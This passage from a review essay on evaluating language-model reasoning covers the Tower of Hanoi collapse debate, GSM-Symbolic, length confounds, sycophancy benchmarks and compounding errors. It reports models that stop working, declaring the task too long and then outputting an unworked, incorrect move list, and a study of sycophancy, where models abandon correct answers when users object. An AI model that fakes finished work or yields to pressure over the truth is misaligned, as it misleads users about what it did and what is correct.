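A list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi can also exceed the token limit. Lawsen first calculated that 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, on the assumption that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step. This would have explained the collapse almost exactly. But readers pointed out that models don't do this in practice, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. (*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) still describes the number of tokens as growing roughly with the square of the number of moves.)

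In the corrected version, each move takes about 10 tokens, so eight disks need about 2,600 tokens, 12 need about 41,000 and 13 need about 82,000. The token limit therefore rules out a correct answer for 13 or more disks, and the reasoning before the answer also counts toward it. Apple's researchers removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, and Lawsen accepts that most models failed well before they reached it.

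Apple's researchers also replied that the first mistake usually comes early in the answer. It came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks (around move 50 in another part of the revised paper) and about move 100 of 1,023 with ten. If the limit had cut off a correct answer, every move up to the cut would have been right.

### Models that stop working on the puzzle

A model may stop early even when it has enough room to finish its answer. Lawsen quotes a Tower of Hanoi answer in which the model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that working through the puzzle by hand needed too many tokens, and give the correct general algorithm. It would then write an incorrect list of moves in the requested format, without having worked out the moves.

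This behaviour could explain the fall in reasoning tokens. A model that does not work through a 511-move solution has less to reason about than one that works through a 127-move solution. The fall would then reflect how the model responds to long tasks rather than a limit on how much it can reason.

Apple's point about early mistakes doesn't answer this objection, because a model that lists moves without working them out will probably go wrong early too. Claude sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as inconsistent use of a learned method, but Claude might instead have given up on the larger puzzle and put less work into it.

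Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often models gave up on Tower of Hanoi problems. They gave six models 30 problems at each of nine sizes between 2 and 12 disks, and varied the rod labels to discourage memorised answers. They then used a language model to search each model's reasoning for statements that the full answer would be too long to write out. The table shows the share of failures they attributed to giving up for this reason, along with accuracy at two sizes.

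| Model | Failures attributed to giving up | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 have the highest shares, and they were the two thinking models in Apple's main comparison. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the models that Apple studied most closely.

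But the other rows suggest that giving up wasn't the only obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly ever gave up, yet it had the lowest accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up far less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but did only somewhat better. If the older model had failed mainly because it gave up, the newer one should have improved on it by much more.

These figures are rough. Human annotators checked a sample of 50 pieces of reasoning and found that the automatic method wrongly flagged about 21% of those without such a statement and missed 20% of those with one. Some of the paper's accuracy figures, such as 98% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at five disks, are impossible with 30 attempts that each pass or fail. At the paper's estimate of 25 tokens per move, a 12-disk answer from Claude would need about 102,000 tokens, but its limit was 64,000. Failures at that size are therefore not evidence about ability,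 whether or not the model mentioned length.

A remark about length also doesn't prove that the model gave up. Igbinedion and colleagues found that, after controlling for the model and the number of disks, accuracy was 15 points lower when the reasoning contained such a remark. Accuracy would have been zero if the remark always meant giving up, so some models evidently remarked on the length and still solved the puzzle.

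Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to change the behaviour directly. They trained a small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning from successful attempts that expressed no worries about length. They used even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing. With five disks, the success rate rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With seven, the share of attempts that expressed such worries fell from 63% to 34%, but the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle in 30 to two.

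The models' giving up therefore undermines Apple's interpretation of the shrinking reasoning effort, and it probably explains many of the failures at nine or more disks. But it doesn't explain most failures by models that kept going.

### Removing the randomness

Random sampling may also cause some failures. Language models normally pick each token at random, with likelier tokens chosen more often. Over hundreds of moves, this could produce a wrong move even if the model gave the correct move the highest probability every time.

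To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, a setting that always picks the most likely token. The collapse remained on all four puzzles and came slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi. R1 failed with eight disks at temperature zero, whereas with normal sampling it succeeded in 18.2% of attempts at that size and failed completely only at nine.

This counts against random sampling as the main cause, at least for R1. But repeated attempts at each size provide little more evidence than a single attempt, because at temperature zero a model gives nearly the same answer every time, and the Tower of Hanoi has only one standard starting position for each number of disks. The test also does not rule out the possibility that small errors accumulate, since a model's most likely next move can occasionally be wrong.

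### Knowing the method and carrying it out

If the models had failed because they couldn't find a plan, a written procedure should have improved their results. It didn't, which suggests that the difficulty lies in carrying out a plan and that the Tower of Hanoi curve doesn't mainly measure the ability to find one. Shojaee and colleagues count difficulty carrying out a plan as a limit on reasoning too, but a test of planning is supposed to reveal a different limit.

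One objection is that the models already knew the procedure for this famous puzzle, so supplying it in the prompt gave them no new information. Apple's researchers replied that the result was the same for checker jumping, which is probably less familiar. But the procedure they supplied for checker jumping is a search that tries possible moves one after another and backs out of dead ends, so a model following it would still have to find the solution. The reply would be stronger if the prompt had given a rule that picks the correct move each time.

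Lawsen tested knowledge of the method in another way, by asking models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy and in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Writing out the solution would have meant listing 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result.

The programs show that these models had a general solution to the Tower of Hanoi. But the program for 15 disks is the same as the program for three, so Lawsen's version of the task doesn't get harder as the number of disks grows. Writing the program is also a standard exercise, and the models may have recalled it from training. A correct program is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can plan, as is a failed list of moves. Lawsen's result doesn't contradict Apple's narrower finding that the models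 couldn't reliably write out a few hundred moves.

### When a larger puzzle is easier

All of these arguments assume that a larger puzzle is harder, but Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that this isn't always true. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro river crossings with between 2 and 100 pairs, and ran each version ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It did worst with a three-seat boat and four or five pairs, especially five, and it also used the most tokens on those puzzles.

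With four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, which moves one more pair to the far bank each time. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, so the safety rule is never broken. Solving the puzzle for 100 pairs takes 197 crossings, but it only requires repeating this procedure.

A three-seat boat can't hold two pairs, so some pairs have to split up. A group that is safe in the boat may leave an unsafe group behind on the bank, or create one when it lands. The solver has to check the boat and both banks before each crossing and may have to try several arrangements. Five pairs can get across in 11 crossings, but Gemini had more trouble with this short solution than with the one that takes 197.

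The difficulty of a river crossing also depends on the number of seats in the boat, so neither the number of pairs nor the length of the answer measures it. The number of seats changed along Apple's difficulty axis, from two for three pairs to three for four pairs. A researcher who tested Gemini only on four and five pairs with a three-seat boat might have concluded that it had reached its limit and would certainly fail with 100 pairs, but that conclusion would have been wrong for a four-seat boat.

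Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain the peak at five pairs by comparing it to a phase transition, a narrow range in which a problem has few solutions and no obvious way to find them. Part of their explanation is wrong, because they say puzzles with three seats and more than five pairs have more solutions, but by their own rule these puzzles have none. The experiment also tested only one model. With ten trials per version, a model with a true failure rate of about one in four could still get a perfect score.

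The result applies less strongly to the Tower of Hanoi. The full solution for eight disks contains the solution for seven disks twice, so writing it out can't be easier than writing out the seven-disk solution. The number of disks therefore at least puts these puzzles in the right order, but it doesn't show how much harder each one is, or why. Lawsen argues that the Tower of Hanoi takes many moves but almost no thought per move. A well-known rule for solving it illustrates this. The smallest disk moves every other turn, always in the same direction around the rods, and on each remaining turn only one legal move doesn't involve that disk.

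Shojaee and colleagues partly accept the point. The models they tested solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that required about 100 moves but consistently failed river crossings that required about ten. They therefore use size only to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles. The experiment with 100 pairs shows that size can be a misleading measure of difficulty within one puzzle too.

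### A few moves at a time

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested whether shorter answers would prevent the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had already reached, so that no single answer had to be long. They tried every size from three to ten disks, ten times each, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They concluded that output limits were only part of the problem.

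In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves and shared a record of what had happened. They began to struggle at only four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing.

Splitting the solution across shorter requests avoids one long answer, but the puzzle still needs the same number of correct moves. One mistake in any request spoils the whole solution, so small errors could still accumulate. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the puzzle at ten disks and varied how many of the opening moves the model had to write. Disk labels were randomly shuffled to rule out memorised solutions. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, which the paper attributes to small random errors accumulating rather than to a failure of reasoning.

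If small errors cause the failures on large puzzles, correcting them should allow models to solve much larger ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system requests one move at a time and supplies only the information needed for that move. It collects answers to each request until one leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards answers with warning signs such as incorrect formatting, because these are more likely to contain other errors.

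Voting works because correct answers agree. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, which is the worst case for voting. Requiring a lead of three votes would then give the right answer about 99.9% of the time, and a larger lead would bring the figure closer to 100%. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, and Meyerson and colleagues found that small models without a thinking mode were good enough.

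Gemini's failure at eight disks is compatible with this success at 20. Dividing the work into short requests didn't help Gemini enough, but dividing it into single moves and correcting errors at each one worked even with weaker models. The success is strong evidence that language models can work out the individual moves in large puzzles, but it isn't evidence that a model would organise the work this way by itself, because the researchers designed the division into steps and the voting.

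### Newer models and the use of tools

Newer models tested without such help still do worse as puzzles get harder, though they don't fail in the same places. In the nine-puzzle study by Utsho and colleagues, all six models solved the two lowest levels of the Tower of Hanoi. The weaker ones began to fail at the third level, and GPT-5 Pro failed at the fourth. On river crossing, where the models Apple tested had failed earliest, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained reliable at levels where the other models often gave no usable answer.

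These results are evidence against a single reasoning limit that every model reaches at similar complexity. But Utsho and colleagues report levels rather than numbers of pairs or disks, so their results can't be compared exactly with Apple's.

The Tower of Hanoi is no longer a hard test when a model has tools to run code, because the model only has to write and run the short program that Lawsen asked for. Some critics asked why Apple hadn't allowed this, since many users of these models have such tools.

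Apple's researchers replied that they wanted to study reasoning, not just obtain correct answers. They compared the models to a student who complains about doing integration by hand when software could do it. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. The researchers added that if a model can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps, it is unlikely to write complex code or coordinate tools well.

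The comparison supports a ban on tools but not Apple's choice of task. A mathematics teacher wouldn't usually judge a student's understanding by setting 1,023 integrals and failing the student for one slip. The prediction about code also fits poorly with Lawsen's test, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models Apple studied, wrote a correct program for a puzzle whose moves it couldn't list. But that program was short and familiar, so the test doesn't show whether the prediction holds for complex code.

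Whether to allow tools depends on the capability being tested. A company that wants a model to solve large scheduling problems should test it with the tools it will have at work. A researcher who wants to know how long a model can follow a procedure without help has good reason to forbid tools, and Apple's results are informative about that. Shojaee and colleagues accept that allowing tools would be more informative when no known program solves the problem, because the model would have to work out a method before writing the code. A puzzle with new rules and a solution too long to write out by hand would test that ability more directly than the Tower of Hanoi.

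## Length, numbers and wording: what else changes when difficulty rises?

Apple's river-crossing puzzles changed the size of the boat along with the number of pairs, so their results couldn't show the effect of extra pairs alone. Many other benchmarks have a less obvious version of this problem, because their harder items are also longer, use larger numbers or contain ambiguous statements. Any of these differences can violate the control premise, the assumption that nothing else relevant changed between the easy items and the hard ones.

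### New names and numbers for old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, suspected that some models had seen the GSM8K arithmetic problems in training. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with changeable names and numbers and used a program to generate 50 new versions of each. They then compared 25 models' scores on the new versions with their scores on the 100 originals.

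Most models did worse on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it's score fell from 87.0% to 79.1% and Phi-2's from 53.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-4o's hardly changed (95.0% to 94.9%). Changing the numbers lowered average scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also built a difficulty axis by removing or adding clauses. One problem is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. One extra clause lowers the per-minute rate again after 25 minutes, and another gives a 25% discount on bills over $10. In a separate test, they added a statement meant to be irrelevant. The table shows the percentage of problems that four of the models solved.

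| Model | One clause removed | Standard | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solutions from their training data. They argued that the number of reasoning steps rose steadily with each clause while accuracy fell faster and faster.

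The phone problem shows why the number of clauses is a poor measure of steps. With a single price, the answer takes one multiplication. The standard version takes four operations, and the version with one added clause takes seven. The discount then requires a comparison and a percentage, which are new kinds of operation. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step, but this unevenness weakens their argument from the shape of the curve. Each clause also makes the problem longer. o1-preview's scores hardly changed, so even in 2024 not all language models showed the decline.

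### Chance and larger numbers

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) starts from the point that a score based on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini solved 88 of the 100 original questions, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 80% to 93%. Its average of 82.1% on the new versions is inside that range.

When Ivanova and colleagues tested each model separately, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful. The published table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned variant identical scores on the new versions, although their scores on the originals differ by 17 points. The two variants of Llama3-8b also have identical scores on the new versions, despite a 13-point difference on the originals. The researchers also looked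 for an overall trend in two sets of seven models, chosen so that no two came from the same line. The evidence for a decline was weak (p = 0.047 in one set and 0.078 in the other).

They also questioned what the spread in scores means. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that scores varied more from one set of 100 questions to another as they added clauses, and took this as a sign that models were less able to match the problems to familiar patterns. But chance variation is largest when a model succeeds about half the time. On 100 independent questions, the standard deviation is 3 points at a 90% success rate and 5 points at 50%. The spread should therefore grow as scores fall towards 50%, regardless of why they fall.

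Another criticism concerned the size of the numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template draws the total from a range of 100 to 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models added numbers of different lengths, then estimated how often each would get all three calculations in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the originals and 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point gap is most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the benchmark, though it comes from a single template. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points.

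Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their critics were wrong to treat a model's answers like tosses of a weighted coin. In their view, a model that understood a problem would solve it every time, whatever the names in it. They showed that Gemma2-9b sometimes failed renamed versions of problems it had solved, but accepted that, on the critics' assumptions, the drops were not statistically significant. The failures are good evidence that the model was inconsistent. But inconsistency doesn't have to lower the average, because a model may also solve renamed versions of problems it had failed.

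Their reply about arithmetic is stronger. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K, 98.3% on the new versions and 97.1% on the versions with two added clauses. At 97.1%, even a solution with ten calculations would have no arithmetic errors about 75% of the time, yet the model solved only 41.8% of the problems with two added clauses. Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain most of the decline as clauses were added, though they could explain part of the much smaller drop between the original problems and the new versions.

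*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-examined that smaller drop in 2026. It reran 20 of the open models and recorded the result for every question, so that it could compare each problem with its own variants. This test is more sensitive than comparing two averages, and it found a significant change in 8 of the 20 models. When the paper also controlled for the size of the numbers in each question, the change was no longer significant in 4 of those 8.

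The researchers then varied the prompt to find out why scores fell. Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when the prompt's worked examples used different wording. The difference disappeared when the model wrote a Python function and a computer did the arithmetic, so the larger numbers were probably the cause. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the numbers explained little of the drop, which appeared only with the original prompt. The researchers found no better explanation for these two models than reliance on patterns learned in training.

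The reanalysis covers only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Its non-significant results don't prove that the other models were unaffected, since a real drop of a few points could easily go undetected with only 100 original problems. But the results show that similar drops on the same benchmark can have different causes in different models.

### Statements that may not be irrelevant

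The largest drops came from the irrelevant statements. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that the drop was statistically significant for every model.

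Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to help the models by showing them eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra statement, but this made little difference to most of them. These examples didn't show how to handle a distracting statement, so treating the extra statement as relevant might have been reasonable.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems containing irrelevant statements, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added statement was irrelevant and accepted only 117. For example, it accepted "4 of the boys are siblings of some of the girls" but rejected "though last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each".

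On the full set, the drop was almost the same as in Apple's experiment. On the 117 accepted problems, scores fell by no more than 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. In a second check, Claude Opus accepted 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero.

This is good evidence that newer models can ignore some irrelevant statements. It is weaker evidence that the original drops came from ambiguity, because language models decided which statements were ambiguous. If models share a tendency to use information they should ignore, a model judge may reject exactly the statements that mislead other models. Many people would find it obvious that last season's bags don't matter to a question about this season's. A panel of people could settle whether the rejected problems are ambiguous by solving them. If the panel also disagreed about the answers,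 the problems would be unfair to models too.

### Adding text without changing the task

Extra clauses make a problem longer as well as harder. The FLenQA test, like RULER, can change the length alone. Levy and colleagues (2024) built it for *Same Task, More Tokens* from three reasoning tasks with 100 basic problems each. The answers are true or false, in equal numbers. The researchers designed the basic problems so that models would solve most of them without added text, then varied the length, the kind of background text and the distance between the relevant facts.

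The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes 12,000 questions that range from 250 to 3,000 tokens. Some of the text added to lengthen them comes from other problems of the same type, and some comes from books. The relevant facts may be at the beginning, middle or end, or scattered at random.

Average accuracy in Levy and colleagues' experiment fell from 92% for the basic problems to 68% at 3,000 tokens. Guessing would give 50%, so the models lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, at a length far below their input limits. Later models did better. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved significantly on FLenQA after training to reason at length and overtook GPT-4o. The Phi-4 report suggests that this training may also help models handle longer text.

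The decline can occur even when a model can find all the relevant facts, so failed retrieval may not fully explain it. Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five models on mathematics, question answering and programming, using cases where the models could retrieve the relevant information perfectly. Performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the input stayed well within the lengths the models were supposed to handle.

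Du and colleagues then made the relevant facts even easier to use by putting them immediately before the question, but scores dropped by a similar amount. The drop was also similar when they replaced the irrelevant text with blank space, and even when they prevented the model from using the irrelevant tokens at all. In that last version, the problem differed from a short one almost only in the position of the relevant tokens in the input. Length can therefore lower a score even when nothing distracts the model and the relevant facts are easy to find.

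They also found that a prompt telling the model to repeat the relevant facts before solving the problem partly restored performance, because it turned a long problem into a short one.

The effect of length also depends on wording. In many tests of long text, including the simplest task in RULER, the question shares words with the sentence that answers it, so a model can find the sentence by matching words. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed most of this overlap in *NoLiMa*. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

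Of 13 models that were supposed to handle at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as high at 32,000 tokens as they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Its score on short texts shows that it could connect the landmarks with the cities, so missing knowledge can't explain the fall. A designer who measured the effect of length only on questions that share words with the text would probably underestimate it for questions that don't.

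### Separating length from difficulty

Outside such experiments, longer problems are often harder. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, studied 607 new mathematics problems written by experts. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried each problem five times. Failures were more common on problems with longer statements (a correlation of 0.28) and longer reference solutions (0.32). They estimate that doubling the length of the statement is associated with a failure rate about 8 percentage points higher.

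Cabrera and colleagues describe these results as correlations and don't claim that length caused the failures. A long statement may contain more conditions to satisfy. The models never saw the reference solutions, so the length of a solution is mainly a sign of how much work the problem requires. The selection of problems could also have made length look less important than it would in an ordinary set. The researchers kept only problems that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.2 had already failed to solve, so any short problem in the set had to be hard for some other reason.

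Another approach is to compare easy and hard items of the same length. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) does this for models that generate images from text. Its harder prompts ask for more objects, impose more requirements, such as colours and positions, and tend to be longer. For the comparison, it uses about 100 prompts of 50 to 77 tokens at each of three difficulty levels. The average lengths were 65, 63 and 67 tokens, yet most kinds of accuracy still fell as difficulty rose.

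They also estimated the separate effects of length and of "compositional load", a count of the objects and requirements in a prompt. The table shows how much each accuracy score changed, in standardized units, when one of these rose by one standard deviation and the other stayed the same. Negative numbers mean lower accuracy.

| Skill | Compositional load | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the right number of objects | −0.363 | +0.022 |
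| Placing objects correctly | −0.191 | +0.034 |
| Using the right colours | −0.130 | −0.007 |
| Showing the right emotions | −0.013 | −0.120 |

For the first three skills, load mattered and length had no clear effect. For emotions, it was the other way round. Whether load matters more than length therefore depends on the skill, as Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque acknowledge.

When easy and hard prompts are matched for length, less of the text in the easy prompts states requirements. An easy prompt has few requirements, so it can reach 65 tokens only by including more description that isn't a requirement. The matched prompts had about 18 nouns each at the easy level and 19 at the hard level, although the easy ones asked for fewer objects, so the easy prompts must have contained more incidental nouns.

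The reverse problem affects TIIF-Bench, an earlier benchmark that compares short and long versions of the same prompt. In one short prompt, a cup is to the left of a pig. The long version adds that the cup is "a simple vessel of ceramic or maybe porcelain" and that the scene is quiet and still. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque counted such details as requirements and found that more than 90% of the long versions they examined had more requirements than the short ones. A drop in accuracy on the long versions could come from the extra words, the extra requirements or both. FLenQA avoids this problem because its added text doesn't change what the model has to do.

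### Scores that rise with difficulty

Other factors that change with difficulty can also raise the score. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) gave models mathematics problems in eight languages at four levels of difficulty and told them to think in the language of the problem. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results at the lowest level (school mathematics) and the next (high-school and university mathematics).

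| Language | Accuracy, low level | Accuracy, medium level | Thinking in the requested language, low level | Thinking in the requested language, medium level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 47.5% | 50.9% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| Swahili | 4.5% | 35.7% | 89.9% | 1.9% |
| Telugu | 22.9% | 41.9% | 99.2% | 11.7% |

The model's Swahili scores were higher on university mathematics than on school mathematics. Shafique and Marchisio suggest that it solved more of the harder problems because it had switched to a language it handles better. If so, the low score on school mathematics would mostly reflect the difficulty of reasoning in Swahili, and the scores would not show that university mathematics is easier.

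This explanation fits the figures, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The medium problems also differ from the easy ones in content and may depend less on understanding a story told in Swahili. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having the model solve the easy Swahili problems while thinking in English. If its accuracy rose well above 4.5%, the language of its reasoning would be the likely cause. Shafique and Marchisio let two models choose their own language for thinking, but used this test to check the language of the answers, not to compare accuracy across levels.

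Confounds can also hide a real difference. Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether AI agents take the same steps when they get the same task in another language. Short lists of steps tend to look more alike than long ones, and two empty lists match perfectly. They measured the effect of language as the gap between how similar two runs were in the same language and how similar they were in different languages. This gap rose from 0.063 with unequal output limits to 0.088 with equal limits, so the unequal limits had made the effect of language look smaller than it was.

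### The condition a benchmark left out

When two features always change together, no analysis of the existing scores can separate their effects. That requires a new condition in which only one of them changes. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, created such a condition for SycEval, a benchmark of sycophancy, which here means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees.

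SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. On its mathematics problems, it found sycophancy in 61.75% of cases with early objections and 56.52% with late ones, and it attributed the difference to timing. But the wording differed too. In an early objection, the user has to propose an answer, because the model hasn't given one to criticize yet. In the mildest late objection, the user says "I think you are wrong are you sure?" without proposing an answer.

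Gupta and colleagues added a late objection that also named an answer. Comparing it with the original late objection shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection shows the effect of timing. The table gives, in percentage points, how much each effect changed the share of replies that matched the user's suggestion. SycEval's own comparison would measure the total of the two effects.

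| Model and type of question | Total | Naming an answer | Objecting early instead of late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.3 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

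In three of the five rows, late objections are more persuasive than early ones, although the original comparison would suggest the opposite in all five. Gupta and colleagues tested small open models, whereas SycEval tested commercial ones, so the figures from Gupta and colleagues don't show how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming.

SycEval also grades objections on four levels of strength, from a bare objection to one supported by a fake citation. Among the late objections, only the two strongest levels name an answer, so more sycophancy at those levels could come from either the stronger argument or the suggested answer. Gupta and colleagues checked their explanation by adding a named answer at each level. With free answers from Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the sycophancy rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weakest levels. At the two strongest, where the original objection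 already named an answer, it changed the rate by only a few points.

Even an instruction about the format of the answer can affect the results. When Gupta and colleagues moved such an instruction from the objection to the original question, the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B gave in to the objection rose by 19.0 points, while Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 7.8 points on the same 36 questions. The wording of the instruction also changed slightly, but the opposite results mean that a single template can favour one model over another.

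### A worked factorial example

A factorial design, like that of GSM-Infinite, includes every combination of features. In a hypothetical example, a model answers questions that take either two or eight reasoning steps and come with either a short or a long text.

| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 95% | 80% |
| Eight steps | 85% | 45% |

A benchmark whose harder questions also have longer texts would include only the 95% and 45% conditions. It would show a fall of 50 points, and its designer might attribute all of it to the extra steps.

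The other two conditions show that this would be wrong. Six more steps lower accuracy by 10 points when the text is short, and a longer text lowers it by 15 points when there are only two steps. If these effects added up, accuracy on the hardest questions would be 70%, but it is 45%. The remaining 25-point drop comes from combining more steps with longer text, which statisticians call an interaction.

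Keeping the text the same length would prevent the designer from confusing the effect of length with the effect of extra steps, but the measured effect of the steps would depend on the length chosen. Six more steps lower the score by 10 points with a short text and by 35 with a long one, so neither figure is the effect of the steps in general.

The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), the four results become:

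| | Short text | Long text |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 2.94 | 1.39 |
| Eight steps | 1.73 | −0.20 |

On the log-odds scale, more steps lower the result by 1.21 and a longer text lowers it by 1.56. Subtracting both from 2.94 gives about 0.18, which corresponds to an accuracy of 54%. The actual result is −0.20, so the interaction is about 0.38. That is 12% of the total fall of 3.15, whereas in percentage points the interaction was half of the total. If accuracy on the hardest questions had been 54%, the interaction would have been about zero on the log-odds scale but still 16 percentage points.

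If each condition had 100 separate questions, the interaction of 25 percentage points would be more than three times its standard error, which is strong evidence that it isn't due to chance. The interaction of 0.38 in log odds would be well below one standard error. Two researchers could therefore analyse the same 400 answers and disagree about whether long texts make extra steps harder.

The choice of scale depends on the question. The log-odds scale suits a theory in which every demand adds to an item's difficulty and the model has one ability to meet it, as in the logistic formula. Another theory might treat the two demands as separate hurdles, each of which stops a fixed share of attempts. Extra steps alone reduce accuracy from 95% to 85%, and a longer text alone reduces it to 80%, so this theory predicts about 72% with both (95% × 85/95 × 80/95). The result of 45% would count heavily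 against it. A company that wants to know how many of its long, complicated requests will fail needs neither theory, because the table already shows that 55 in every 100 do.

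## Can small repeated errors explain a sudden fall in accuracy?

If every step of a solution must be right, a small chance of error at each step can make scores fall steeply as solutions get longer, even when the model isn't missing any capability. Suppose a model gets each move of the Tower of Hanoi right with probability p, regardless of earlier moves, and one wrong move fails the puzzle. It gets the first two moves right with probability p × p, and all n moves right with probability p^n. The table shows p^n for three values of p, the per-step accuracy.

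| Disks | Moves | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90.3% |

A researcher who tested the model in the 99% column would probably report a collapse at seven or eight disks. Raising the accuracy of each move by less than one percentage point shifts the collapse beyond ten disks without giving the model any new kind of ability.

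Plotting accuracy against the number of disks makes the fall look more sudden. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it squares the accuracy and multiplies it by p, the accuracy per step. If p is 99.9%, the scores from eight to twelve disks are 77%, 60%, 36%, 13% and 2%.

In the p^n model, where p is the accuracy of each step and n is the number of steps, overall accuracy drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or roughly 0.69/(1 − p) when p is close to 1. This happens after 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 if p is 99.9%, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can take about ten times as many steps before its accuracy falls to one half. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats p^n only as a baseline, because a model may recover from an error and errors at different steps may depend on each other.

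### The compounding-error argument

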